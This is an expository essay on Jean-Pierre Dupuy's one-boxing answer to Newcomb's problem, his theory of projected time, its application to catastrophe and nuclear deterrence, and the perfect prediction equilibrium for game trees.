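# Dupuy's projected time and the perfect prediction equilibrium, 1992 to 2020

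## What is Newcomb's problem, and why does Dupuy take one box?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. A person must choose between two options after someone else has predicted her choice, almost certainly correctly, and set the rewards based on that prediction. Two ordinary principles of good decision-making then lead to opposite choices, and philosophers have argued since 1969 over which to follow.

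Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French philosopher who has taught at Stanford and at the École Polytechnique in Paris, where he was the founding director of the research centre CREA. He edited *Self-Deception and Paradoxes of Rationality* (1998). He defends taking one box, the less orthodox of the two answers. From it he developed an unusual account of time and later, with Ghislain Fourny and Stéphane Reiche, a method for solving games whose players foresee one another's moves.

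### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it. Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He imagines a being that has predicted people's choices many times and, as far as anyone knows, has never been wrong. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she arrives, the being puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it predicts two-boxing. She knows all of this except the prediction.

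| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two boxes comes from comparing the payoffs within each column of the table. The prediction has already been made, so the chooser is in one column or the other, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each. Game theorists call such an option dominant, meaning that it is the best one in every possible case.

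The case for one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction matches the choice, whichever choice it is. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000*p* on average. Two-boxing is worth $1,000*p* + $1,001,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*. One-boxing has the higher average when *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, the averages are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

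A two-boxer can reject this calculation and still maximise expected value by using a different probability. Let *q* be the probability that the million is already in the box, which nothing she does now can change. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*. The two sides therefore disagree about which probabilities to use, and Fernandes (2020), in *Problema de Newcomb*, traces the modern dispute over what it means to maximise utility back to this puzzle. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act, while causal decision theory weights it by what the act would bring about. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, writes that two-boxers "give priority to causal beliefs, and one-boxers to evidential beliefs".

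Most game theorists take both boxes. Dupuy takes one, as Newcomb himself would have. *The philosopher's paradox* lists Michael Dummett, Terence Horgan and Huw Price among the defenders of one box.

### Causal and counterfactual dependence

Dupuy defends one-boxing by distinguishing causal dependence from counterfactual dependence, which usually occur together. B depends causally on A when A helps bring about B. B depends counterfactually on A when B would have been different had A been different, whether or not A causes B.

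Suppose a couple has eaten together for thirty years. At three in the afternoon, the wife buys a bottle of red wine because she knows that her husband will decide to cook steak. His decision at seven cannot have caused her purchase at three. There are two reasonable answers to what would have happened if he had decided on fish. One is that she would have foreseen it and bought white. The other is that the red was already on the table, so they would have drunk it with the fish. The first answer holds fixed the wife's knowledge of her husband, while the second holds fixed the bottle.

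*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) describes the same difference between one-boxers and two-boxers. A two-boxer who gets $1,000 thinks the prediction would have been the same had she taken one box, so she would have found that box empty. A one-boxer who gets the million thinks that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have $1,000. The authors regard both as rational, since each maximises her gain under her own assumption about whether the past would have been different.

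They also treat counterfactual dependence as the same thing as statistical dependence, once choices and events count as random variables. But the two can differ. A falling barometer and a coming storm are statistically dependent, yet pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. A correlation shows how two things have gone together so far, but the one-boxer also needs the prediction to have been right if she had chosen differently.

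Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, put the disagreement into the language of probability. Let *y* stand for the choice and *g* for the prediction. There are two ways to break down the joint probability of the pair:

- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) P(*y*). The predictor controls how the prediction goes with each choice, and the chooser controls only how likely she is to make each choice. If the predictor sets a perfect match, her best move is one box, for $1,000,000.
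- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) P(*g*). The predictor controls only how likely each prediction is. The chooser controls what she does given the prediction and, since she cannot see it, does the same in either case. Her best move is both boxes.

The two structures cannot both hold. Suppose the chooser takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the prediction, as the second structure permits. Then no predictor can match her every time, and the predictor loses the control it has under the first structure. Wolpert and Benford show that this conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy, which is why they call the predictor's perfection a red herring. The threshold of 0.5005 still matters to someone who has already accepted the first structure. On their account, expected utility and dominance never conflict, because the two camps are solving different games.

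This explains why, as Nozick reported, people split almost evenly and many on each side think the other half "is just being silly". But it does not settle which game a person facing the boxes is in. A two-boxer can also cite a footnote in which Wolpert and Benford grant that, in the usual vocabulary of causal diagrams, the choice influences the prediction in the first game, and that stating this game in conventional game theory would require the chooser to move first, which contradicts the story. Dupuy wants the first game without backward causation, so he must explain how the past can depend on a choice that does not cause it.

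### Peter, Mary and the trouble with trust

Dupuy finds the structure of Newcomb's problem in ordinary dealings between people, so the puzzle matters more than it would if it needed a superhuman predictor. Game theory studies these dealings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that each agent considers how the others are deliberating, while they consider how she is.

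A game tree represents a game that people play in turns. Each node is a point at which one player must move, each branch is a possible move, and each end point lists what the players receive. Fourny and colleagues use a small example they call the assurance game, which models an exchange where one side has to deliver first. Peter moves first. If he stops, both players get 0. If he trusts Mary, she can then cooperate or defect. If she cooperates, both get 1. If she defects, she gets 2 and Peter gets −1.

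A strategy is a complete plan for a player, including what to do at nodes that play may never reach. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only her own. Here the only Nash equilibrium is "stop" paired with "defect". If the strategies are "trust" and "cooperate", Mary would gain by switching to "defect". If they are "trust" and "defect", Peter would gain by switching to "stop". If they are "stop" and "cooperate", Peter would gain by switching to "trust".

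In some games, a Nash equilibrium depends on an empty threat, a plan that a player would not carry out if the moment came. In 1965, Reinhard Selten excluded such cases with the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every plan to be the best one from every node onward. Backward induction finds this equilibrium by starting from the last move and working toward the first. Mary, if trusted, prefers 2 to 1, so she defects. Peter foresees this and prefers 0 to −1, so he stops, and both end with 0.

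An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Of the three outcomes in this game, only (0, 0) is not Pareto-optimal, since both players prefer (1, 1). Yet standard reasoning leads to (0, 0). Mary would promise to cooperate, but her promise is not credible, because once Peter has trusted her she does better by breaking it.

The reasoning is odd, as well as the result. In another of Fourny and colleagues' examples, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns either to pocket the pile and end the game or to leave it and let it grow. Whoever has the last turn will take the pile. The player before her, foreseeing that, will take it one turn earlier, and so on back to the start, where the first player pockets a single dollar. Now suppose the first player leaves the dollar. According to the argument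 that is supposed to guide the second player, no rational player makes that move. She can hardly go on assuming that her opponent is rational, yet the argument needs that assumption at her node. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, sees this backward induction paradox as a general weakness of theories that reason about nodes rational players never reach.

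Not everyone draws a radical conclusion from the backward induction paradox. Livet (1998), in *Jeux évolutionnaires et paradoxe de l'induction rétrograde*, thinks it disappears if players may revise their beliefs about one another during the game. Wolfgang Spohn, himself a one-boxer, accepts that backward induction is valid under suitable conditions, including full rationality and enough common knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on). Dupuy instead treated the paradox as a form of Newcomb's problem.

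### A power over the past

Dupuy began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Fourny's account, Dupuy's 1992 paper, "Two Temporalities, Two Rationalities: A New Look at Newcomb's Paradox", connected this game with the structure of prediction in Newcomb's problem. If each player predicts the other as well as the being in Newcomb's problem predicts the chooser, then a player can reason, "If I were to defect, the opponent would defect as well", and cooperation becomes the better choice. Steven Brams had already discussed analogies between the two problems in 1975, as Weber (2016) notes. Dupuy added the idea that each kind of rationality goes with its own conception of time, as his paper's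 title suggests.

Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, widened the range of cases. He starts from behaviour that economists commonly call irrational: copying others under uncertainty, adjusting one's beliefs to relieve an inner conflict, weakness of will, and the sunk cost fallacy, in which someone sticks with a bad investment because of what she has already spent on it. He finds that in all of these the agent credits herself with a power over the past and observes herself as if from outside. Someone who sits through a dreadful play because the ticket was expensive, for example, acts rather as though staying could turn the purchase into a good one. Dupuy finds the same two features in people who make the evidential choice in Newcomb problems with a common cause, where one hidden factor causes both the act and the outcome, and he defends that choice as rational.

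The standard example comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Suppose, contrary to what medicine has established, that he was right and smoking itself does no harm. In this example, with invented figures, smoking is worth 1 to a person who enjoys it and cancer is worth −100. Of those who smoke, 20% get cancer; of those who abstain, 2% do. An evidential reasoner who uses these rates gets 1 − 20 = −19 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so she abstains. A causal reasoner smokes, because she already either has the gene or lacks it. Her risk is the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking leaves her better off by 1.

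Causal theorists think the person who abstains has mistaken a symptom for a cause, since abstaining spares her the bad news but does not make the disease less likely. Most people find this convincing, and Dupuy once did too. *Science without Philosophy* (2018), his essay against replacing causes with correlations in the use of big data, uses the same example and concludes that if a gene lies behind both smoking and cancer, "there is no reason to quit". He appeals to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that an option is better if it is better whether or not some hidden fact holds. Two-boxers make the same argument, and it is in tension with the defence of evidential choice in *Temps et rationalité*. One way to reconcile the two is to say that the gene, unlike Newcomb's being, makes no prediction, because it makes smoking more likely but does not adjust to whatever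 the smoker would decide. If so, Dupuy's case for taking one box should not rely on the smoking example.

### The Calvinist's choice

Dupuy's other example, which suits him better, comes from Max Weber's thesis about Protestantism and capitalism. He uses it in *Not to Know What One Knows*, a 1995 essay on self-deception, for its logic and not for its historical accuracy. In this example, God has decided from all eternity who is saved and who is damned, and nobody can earn a place among the saved. But grace shows itself through signs. A believer acquires these signs by acting, chiefly through success in a life of unceasing and methodical work, and cannot find them by looking inward. Such a life requires sacrifice.

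Idleness is the dominant strategy because work cannot change whether a person is saved or damned. Weber thought that fatalism was the logical consequence of predestination, and he set out to explain why the mass of believers worked instead. Others have since noticed the parallel with Newcomb's problem. Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, calls the match exact, and Howell, in *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin*, uses it to find a reason for piety.

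Lutherans accused the Calvinists of covertly reintroducing salvation by works. They said that people who go to such lengths to acquire the signs of grace behave as if the signs produced the grace, and they called this magic. Dupuy sees this as the same charge that causal decision theorists bring against one-boxers. The modern version of the charge is self-deception. The Calvinists believe that they have placed themselves among the elect by choosing to acquire the signs. They also believe that they have not, since only God can do so. These beliefs contradict each other, and the Calvinists hide the first from themselves because they want to think that God chose them.

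Dupuy grants that this is a possible reading and offers another, in which the believer holds both that God chose her, so she did not place herself among the elect, and that she was free to choose otherwise when she chose a life of work. These beliefs are consistent if an act can be free even though something earlier determined it, a position philosophers call compatibilism. Had she been idle, she would have been a different person, one of the damned, because God's decree fits the lives people lead. So she has the power to do something such that, if she did it, the past would have been different. Dupuy calls this a "counterfactual power over the past", a term he borrows from the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga. It involves no backward causation, because the believer changes nothing that has already happened, but Dupuy says that she can still choose her own predestination.

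The reply succeeds against the charge of self-deception, because someone can hold these two beliefs without hiding anything from herself. The Polish philosopher Adrian Kuźniar has also argued that counterfactual control over the past is compatible with the principle, correctly interpreted, that nobody can influence the past.

The reply does not by itself show that the believer *ought* to work. A causal theorist can accept every step, including the claim that an idle believer would have been among the damned, and still hold that a person should choose by what her act causes. The believer's work does not cause her salvation. Dupuy therefore needs a further premise, that counterfactual dependence should guide rational choice when it differs from causal dependence. He also needs the decree to match the believer's choice in every possible case. This is a given in the theology, much as the predictor's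 reliability is in Newcomb's story, but between human beings it has to be argued for.

### The promise as a Newcomb problem

*Temps et rationalité* claims that the backward induction paradox is a Newcomb problem, and that exchange in the assurance game can therefore be possible and rational even when it depends on a promise that is not credible under standard theory.

In Newcomb's terms, Peter is the predictor and Mary is the chooser. His trust corresponds to the million in the opaque box, her cooperation to one-boxing, and her defection to two-boxing. Once he has trusted her, defection brings her 2 instead of 1, just as the second box always brings an extra $1,000. But if Peter predicts her well, he will not trust her if she would defect, so she never gets the chance. Suppose that he is right about her with probability *p*, and trusts her exactly when he expects her to cooperate. A disposition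 to cooperate is then worth *p* to her, and a disposition to defect is worth 2(1 − *p*). Cooperation is better once *p* exceeds 2/3, so Peter need only be a fairly good judge of character.

On this view, Mary keeps her word, Peter foresees that she will, and they reach (1, 1). Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy later derived the same outcome using a formal procedure.

The two situations differ in one way that favours the two-boxer. Newcomb's chooser does not know whether the million is there, whereas Mary knows that Peter has trusted her, because otherwise she would have no move to make. The calculation with *p* suits a Mary who is deciding in advance what sort of person to be. But when she is about to move, keeping her promise for Dupuy's reason requires her to think, "If I were to defect, he would not have trusted me", even though she has just seen him trust her. Dupuy's theory of projected time,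 published under that name in 2000, is his attempt to justify that thought.

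## What is projected time, and what did the 2000 paper claim?

Dupuy defends Mary's thought in "Philosophical Foundations of a New Concept of Equilibrium in the Social Sciences: Projected Equilibrium", a paper in a 2000 issue of *Philosophical Studies* on French analytic philosophy. On the ordinary view of time, Mary is wrong to think that Peter would not have trusted her if she were going to defect. Dupuy describes another view on which she is right, and asks how people who share it would interact.

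### Two views of time

Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time "occurring time", in which the past is fixed and the future divides at each decision into branches, only one of which will become real. Someone making a decision holds the past constant and compares the branches ahead. So once Peter has trusted her, Mary compares 2 with 1 and defects.

In projected time, the agent holds the future fixed rather than the past. Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, reconstructs the view from the 2000 paper and Dupuy's later books. In this reconstruction, the future is counterfactually independent of what the agent does now, while the past is counterfactually dependent on it. Causes still come before their effects, so her act helps to produce the future and has no effect on the past.

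| | Occurring time | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| If she had acted differently, the past | would have been the same | would have been different |
| If she had acted differently, the future | would have been different | would have been the same |
| Causation runs | from past to future | from past to future |
| Possibilities that never come about | exist | do not exist |

The dependence of the past is the easier half to accept. Shores, writing in Ankara, notes that New York is at least several hours away, so if he were there now, he would have been in or near it a moment ago. His being there now would not have caused him to be there earlier. Shores and Dupuy both let the past vary, but Shores holds the limits on travel fixed, while Dupuy holds the accuracy of a prediction fixed. Dupuy's assumption is less secure, because Mary might have proved Peter wrong by choosing unexpectedly, whereas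 no choice of hers could change the speed of aeroplanes.

The fixed future is harder to understand. Dupuy illustrates it with Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother despite everything he and his parents do to prevent it. Shores asks how the future can depend on the present causally but not counterfactually, since a different present would seem to cause a different future. An event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose an assassin shoots a king while a colleague waits nearby, ready to fire if she loses her nerve. Her shot causes his death, but he would have died that day without it. The colleague's presence explains why he would have died anyway, but projected time has no such backup. In Mary's case, the future that is supposed to stay the same also includes her own choice.

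On a more modest reading, the fixed future describes how an agent should reason, rather than how the world would unfold. This reading fits the standard Dupuy sets for any metaphysics. In a 2013 lecture quoted by Shores, he asks that a metaphysics be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He compares this with Henri Poincaré's remark that we might choose a non-Euclidean geometry because it is more convenient, not because it is truer.

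Judging projected time by its usefulness makes it easier to defend but creates a new difficulty. Calling a view of time useful means that people will do better if they adopt it than if they do not. This compares two possible futures by what adopting the view would cause, so Dupuy seems to need occurring time to recommend projected time.

### The loop and the three conjectures

In projected time, people foresee a future and react to it, and their reactions cause the future that comes. Dupuy describes this as a loop, which closes when the future they cause is the one they foresaw. Let *x* be the future they foresee and *f*(*x*) the future they would then cause. The loop closes at a fixed point, where *f*(*x*) = *x*. A projected equilibrium is a fixed point that people reach by reasoning this way.

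Suppose that 1,200 drivers listen to a traffic forecast each morning. If it predicts *n* cars on the motorway, *n*/2 drivers take another road and the other 1,200 − *n*/2 use the motorway. A forecast of 1,200 therefore leads to 600 cars, and a forecast of 600 leads to 900. The forecast is correct only if it predicts 800 cars.

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 conference paper, Dupuy counts forecasts of traffic, elections and economic growth among the everyday experiences of projected time. His best example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. He cites the economist Roger Guesnerie, who described its aim as an image of the future optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to make people bring it about. People knew they were making this future themselves, but they coordinated by treating it as given.

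Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that a projected equilibrium always exists, is unique, and is Pareto-optimal. None of these properties follows from the loop alone. Dupuy's own example of a financial bubble casts doubt on existence. If everyone learned that a bubble would burst next month, they would sell today and it would burst at once, so no such forecast could come true. A bank run casts doubt on uniqueness and Pareto-optimality. Depositors who expect a run withdraw their money and cause one, while depositors who expect calm leave their money in the bank and calm continues. Either forecast would come true, and if the bank has to sell its assets cheaply, every depositor may be worse off in the run.

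The conjectures therefore depend on the agents as well as on the loop. Each agent must be rational and must assume that if it had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it. Fourny and colleagues later proved all three properties for games in which players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Their proof does not cover bank runs, because depositors act without seeing what all the others have done.

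In a 2017 essay for the journal *Inference*, Dupuy says that a foreseen future must not imply a past that would have prevented it. Mary's cooperation meets this condition, but her defection does not, because Peter would have foreseen it and not trusted her. The condition also allows the outcome in which Peter stops, since nothing in that outcome prevents him from stopping. Ruling it out requires a further argument about what Peter would gain by trusting Mary.

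### Three axioms that cannot all hold

Dupuy connects the two views of time with a puzzle known as the Master Argument, which the Stoic philosopher Epictetus attributes to Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of the fourth century BC. D’Jeranian (2024), in *D’Aristote aux stoïciens*, gives its three propositions, which ancient philosophers who accepted the argument took to be jointly inconsistent:

- The past is fixed: every truth about the past is necessary.
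- The possible cannot beget the impossible: nothing impossible follows from something possible.
- The future is open: some things are possible that are not true and never will be.

Massie, in *Diodorus Cronus and the Logic of Time*, thinks that Diodorus probably never spelled out the reasoning that modern scholars try to reconstruct. In one common reconstruction, a sea battle is possible tomorrow but will not happen. It was then already true yesterday that the battle would not happen. Because this truth is about the past, it is necessary, and its opposite is impossible. But if the battle did happen, the opposite would have been true, so something impossible would follow from something possible.

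Diodorus denied that the future is open, the Stoic Cleanthes denied that the past is fixed, and Cleanthes's successor Chrysippus accepted that the impossible can follow from the possible.

Occurring time keeps the fixed past and the open future, so if the three axioms really conflict, it must reject the axiom that Chrysippus rejected. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy writes that a catastrophe that people have prevented can no longer take place, though it will always be true that it could have. This supports the comparison with Chrysippus because something possible has become impossible, which is one way to understand "beget".

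In projected time, the future is not open. Dupuy wrote in 2005 that any event that is not part of the present or the future is impossible, much as Diodorus held. But the past also seems not to be fixed in projected time, because it would have been different if the agent had acted differently. The essay in *Inference* tries to avoid Diodorus's conclusion by using Plantinga's claim that not every truth about the past is necessary.

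Dupuy calls his solution to the Master Argument "novel", and the new part appears to be a necessity that works backwards. A catastrophe may fail to occur until it does, but once it has occurred, it will always have been necessary and its absence will always have been impossible. This may be how he keeps the remaining axiom, because nothing possible becomes impossible if, in retrospect, it was never possible. *The Problem of Evil in Literature, Film, and Philosophy* (Dupuy and Chou, 2009), a set of course slides, traces the idea to two French philosophers, Henri Bergson and Jean-Paul Sartre. Bergson thought that an artist creates the possibility of a work together with the work. On Dupuy's reading, Sartre thought that people choose freely but their choices look like destiny in retrospect.

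### Does a perfect predictor leave any choice?

A perfect predictor seems to leave the agent nothing to decide. If Peter cannot be wrong and has foreseen that Mary will cooperate, then she must cooperate, and advising her is pointless.

The objection depends on treating Peter's prediction as necessary. Let P be "Peter predicted that Mary would cooperate" and Q be "Mary cooperates". Perfect prediction makes the link between them necessary, written □(P → Q) in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. By a standard rule, □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), it follows that Q is necessary, but only if P is also necessary. The usual reason for thinking P is necessary is that the prediction is already in the past.

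Dupuy denies that this is enough, and he gives the same answer as he did for the Calvinist. Mary could have defected, and if she had, Peter would have predicted it, so P would have been false. She has no power to prove him wrong, but she does not need that power to have a choice.

The essay in *Inference* compares this answer with "soft determinism", the American philosopher David Lewis's version of compatibilism. Lewis thought that a person can do something such that, if she did it, some law of nature would have been broken. He did not think that anyone can break a law of nature. Plantinga's counterfactual power over the past has the same form, with the past in place of the laws. The essay, which the journal's editors translated and adapted, acknowledges that what Lewis describes still looks like an inability "to the untrained eye". The answer therefore shows that perfect prediction is compatible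 with one kind of freedom. It will not convince anyone who thinks that a free agent must have two options open, given the past exactly as it was.

Dupuy's view that whatever never happens is impossible creates another difficulty, because it makes Mary's defection impossible whenever she cooperates. According to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, any statement about what would follow from something impossible is trivially true. "If she had defected, Peter would not have trusted her" and "If she had defected, Peter would have trusted her" would then both be true, and neither could guide her choice.

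The backward-working necessity helps, because defection is still possible while Mary is deciding and becomes impossible only after she has cooperated. But then the future is not completely fixed when she reasons about it. In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), Dupuy accepts a version of this consequence, since he sees no contradiction in a future that is both necessary and indeterminate. He developed that idea mainly for catastrophes.

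### Enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy's 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* applied projected time to threats such as climate change, and he called the resulting attitude "enlightened doomsaying". He thinks people know enough about these threats but fail to act because they do not believe what they know. He partly blames occurring time. If the future branches, some branch always avoids the catastrophe, and people can assume they are on it. To take the catastrophe seriously, they must think of it as part of the real future.

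Dupuy illustrates this with a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds. He dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that many people have died and that they themselves are the dead. They ask when the catastrophe took place, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark, so that the prophecy "may become false".

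As the carpenter's words show, a successful prophecy of doom leads people to prevent what it foretells, so the loop does not close. This is not a problem in occurring time, where a warning describes only what would happen if nobody took precautions. But prevention in this sense makes the catastrophe a possibility that never comes about, and projected time contains no such possibilities.

Dupuy's solution is to keep the catastrophe in the future as an accident with a very small weight, ε. People avoid it with probability 1 − ε because there is a probability ε that they will not. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would disappear from the future, and so would the reason to avoid it. Dupuy compares the fixed future to a quantum superposition, in which a system combines two states. The future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, and he insists that these are not two branches.

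Much of this works without a new metaphysics. Suppose a forecast of a 2% risk frightens people into taking precautions that leave a risk of exactly 2%. The forecast is correct, even though time branches in the ordinary way. A forecast of zero risk would fail here too, because people would take no precautions. Projected time adds the claim that the catastrophe is already real, which is meant to motivate people.

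Shores finds another device in Dupuy's texts, in which people focus on a moment after the catastrophe and say, without giving a date, that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by then. If that moment arrives and nothing has happened, the statement becomes false, but only from then on, because Dupuy makes the truth of such statements depend on when people make them.

Shores asks what happens next. If people start a new loop each time, they build up a record of predicted futures that never came, which looks very like branching time. If the fixed moment has no date either, it would be enough to say that the catastrophe is certain but people can keep postponing it. He also asks why people could not choose a future without a catastrophe and work towards it, as the French planners did. Dupuy could reply that people who foresee safety will stop making the effort that produces it.

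In his 2023 book, Dupuy says that it may be possible to postpone catastrophe forever, and that its necessity therefore does not amount to fatalism. This would be hard to achieve, because even a steady risk of 1% a year gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. The yearly risk would have to keep shrinking towards zero. Dupuy does not present ε as a yearly risk, but unless it applies to a stated period, readers cannot tell from it how long people can expect to be safe.

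Other critics question whether the doctrine would move anyone to act. Benoît Pelopidas, in "De l'incrédulité à l'action" (2008), points out that Dupuy never turns it into a political programme, and Dupuy grants that it is "not a blueprint for political action". Shores reports the criticism that people who see how hard the doctrine is to put into practice may just hope for luck. Pelopidas also suspects that people must live through a catastrophe before they can fear one enough, which would defeat the doctrine's purpose.

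Shores adds that the doctrine needs people to coordinate on a shared image of the future, but those who profit from fossil fuels have reason to refuse. He cites the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who met wealthy men who wanted to know how to control their guards after society collapsed. These objections count directly against projected time because Dupuy asks that it be useful. They would matter less if he claimed only that it was true.

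### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence avoids part of the coordination problem, because only a few governments need to share an image of the future. It also resembles Mary's promise, but with a threat instead. A state threatens to retaliate if another attacks it, but once an attack has come, retaliation would lead to mutual annihilation. A rational government would not carry out the threat, so a rational enemy has no reason to believe it. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, contrasts this with criminal law, which deters people partly because they see others punished for breaking it. Nuclear deterrence has to work without such examples, because even one would lead to mutual annihilation.

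Some theorists answered that the existence of the weapons is enough to deter, without threats or intentions. Lewis, one of these theorists, said, "You don't tangle with tigers". The strategist Bernard Brodie thought deterrence works well partly because everyone fears it may fail.

Dupuy argues that this "existential deterrence" makes sense only if future events are necessary. In occurring time, an attacker can hope that events will not take the branch that leads to retaliation. In projected time, the fixed future includes both nuclear escalation, which is why deterrence can work, and its absence, which is why the enemies need not destroy each other.

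This defence of deterrence undermines the usual moral excuse for it. Supporters usually say that they form the intention to kill millions only so that they will never have to act on it. Critics reply that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it. A supporter can reject that principle, as Dupuy thinks French nuclear doctrine does. But in projected time the potential and the actual coincide, so the excuse fails. A state with the means to kill a billion people has already, "as it were, killed them", and Dupuy concludes that merely possessing nuclear weapons is a moral abomination. Yet if the catastrophe has only a small weight ε in the future, it is unclear why possessing the weapons should be as bad as using them.

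In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy doubts that deterrence is the main reason nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and he does not claim that history proves his account. States have seldom practised deterrence in its pure form, which would require them to give up missile defence. He also describes several accidents that nearly led to war.

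## How is the perfect prediction equilibrium found, and does the reasoning hold?

Dupuy's condition on foreseen futures leaves two possible outcomes in the assurance game: Peter stops, or he trusts Mary and she cooperates. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy developed a procedure that always leaves exactly one outcome, which they call the perfect prediction equilibrium (PPE). They put their paper online in 2014, revised it in July 2015, and published it in 2018 as a chapter in a Routledge book on economic thought.

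### The games and the players

The procedure works on any finite game tree in which players see every earlier move, nothing depends on chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so replacing Mary's 2 with 200 would not change the equilibrium. The proofs are for two players, but the method extends to any number.

The players are rational one-boxers, and this is common knowledge. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) assumes that the other players would have anticipated any strategy a player picked. Everyone can therefore work out the result before play begins. The procedure looks for an outcome that would still happen if everyone knew it in advance.

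### Two rules

The reasoning starts at the first move and works forward, using two rules:

- Preemption: a player rules out an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, she has another move whose remaining outcomes are all better for her. Foreseeing the outcome, she would have made that other move.
- Rational choice: a player makes a move if all its remaining outcomes are better for her than every remaining outcome of her other moves.

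In the assurance game, Peter gets −1 if Mary defects and 0 if he stops. If he foresaw defection, he would stop, so preemption rules defection out. Trusting Mary can then lead only to cooperation, which gives him 1 instead of 0, so he trusts her. Mary cooperates, and the game ends at (1, 1).

The argument rules out defection by contradiction, so it works even though Peter never actually stops. If the outcome were defection, Peter would foresee it and stop, and Mary would never get to defect. Defection therefore cannot be the outcome.

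The next step also requires that defection stay ruled out after Peter has decided to trust Mary. Fourny contrasts this with a 2009 proposal by Shiffrin, Lee and Zhang, in which players may reconsider outcomes they eliminated earlier. If Mary could reconsider defection once Peter had trusted her, she would choose it, and the standard result would return.

The take-or-leave game applies the same reasoning several times. Fourny and colleagues adjust the payoffs so that the loser's share grows too, which removes ties. In a five-turn version with payoffs of this kind, Peter moves on the odd turns and Mary on the even ones:

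| Who takes the pile | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter, turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary, turn 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter, turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary, turn 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Peter, turn 5 | 5 | 3 |

Peter would rather take 1 on turn 1 than let Mary take the pile on turn 2, so he preempts that outcome. Every later outcome that remains gives him at least 2, so he leaves the pile. Mary can no longer take it on turn 2, so she leaves it too. On turn 3, Peter would rather take 3 than get 2 when Mary takes the pile on turn 4, so he preempts that outcome too. He then leaves the pile because he will get 5 at the end. Play runs to the last turn and gives (5, 3), whereas backward induction ends the game on the first turn at (1, 0).

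### Alternating between branches

Sometimes neither rule settles a choice in one step. Fourny and colleagues show this with a game that has no story attached, the Γ-game. Peter first chooses between a left and a right branch. Depending on later moves, he gets 1 or −1 on the left, and 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 on the right. He cannot simply choose the right, because the 1 on the left is better than the 0 on the right. The eliminations have to go back and forth:

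1. Every outcome on the right is better for Peter than −1, so he preempts the −1.
2. The left now contains only the 1, which is better than 0, so he preempts the 0 on the right.
3. Everything left on the right is better than 1, so he goes right.

He could not have started with the 0, because until he eliminated the −1, going left did not guarantee him anything better.

On the right, Mary can move to (4, 1) or let Peter choose among (2, 3), (5, 0) and (3, 2). She preempts (5, 0), since moving to (4, 1) would give her 1 instead of 0. She then lets Peter choose, and he takes (3, 2). The PPE therefore requires Peter to pass up a payoff of 5 on the game's last move, just as it requires Mary to pass up 2 in the assurance game.

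### Why exactly one outcome survives

Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one PPE. At each node, at least one outcome survives, because no other branch contains anything better than the mover's favourite. If outcomes survived in two branches, the mover would prefer everything left in one branch to her least favourite surviving outcome in the other, because she is never indifferent. She would therefore preempt that outcome, so it could not have survived. Only one branch is left, and she takes it. Repeating the argument at each node leads to a single outcome.

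They also prove that the PPE is Pareto-optimal. Suppose another outcome were better for both players. One player must have eliminated it at some node because one of her moves guaranteed her more. The PPE outcome survived that step, so it must also give her more than the eliminated outcome. This contradicts the assumption that the eliminated outcome was better for both.

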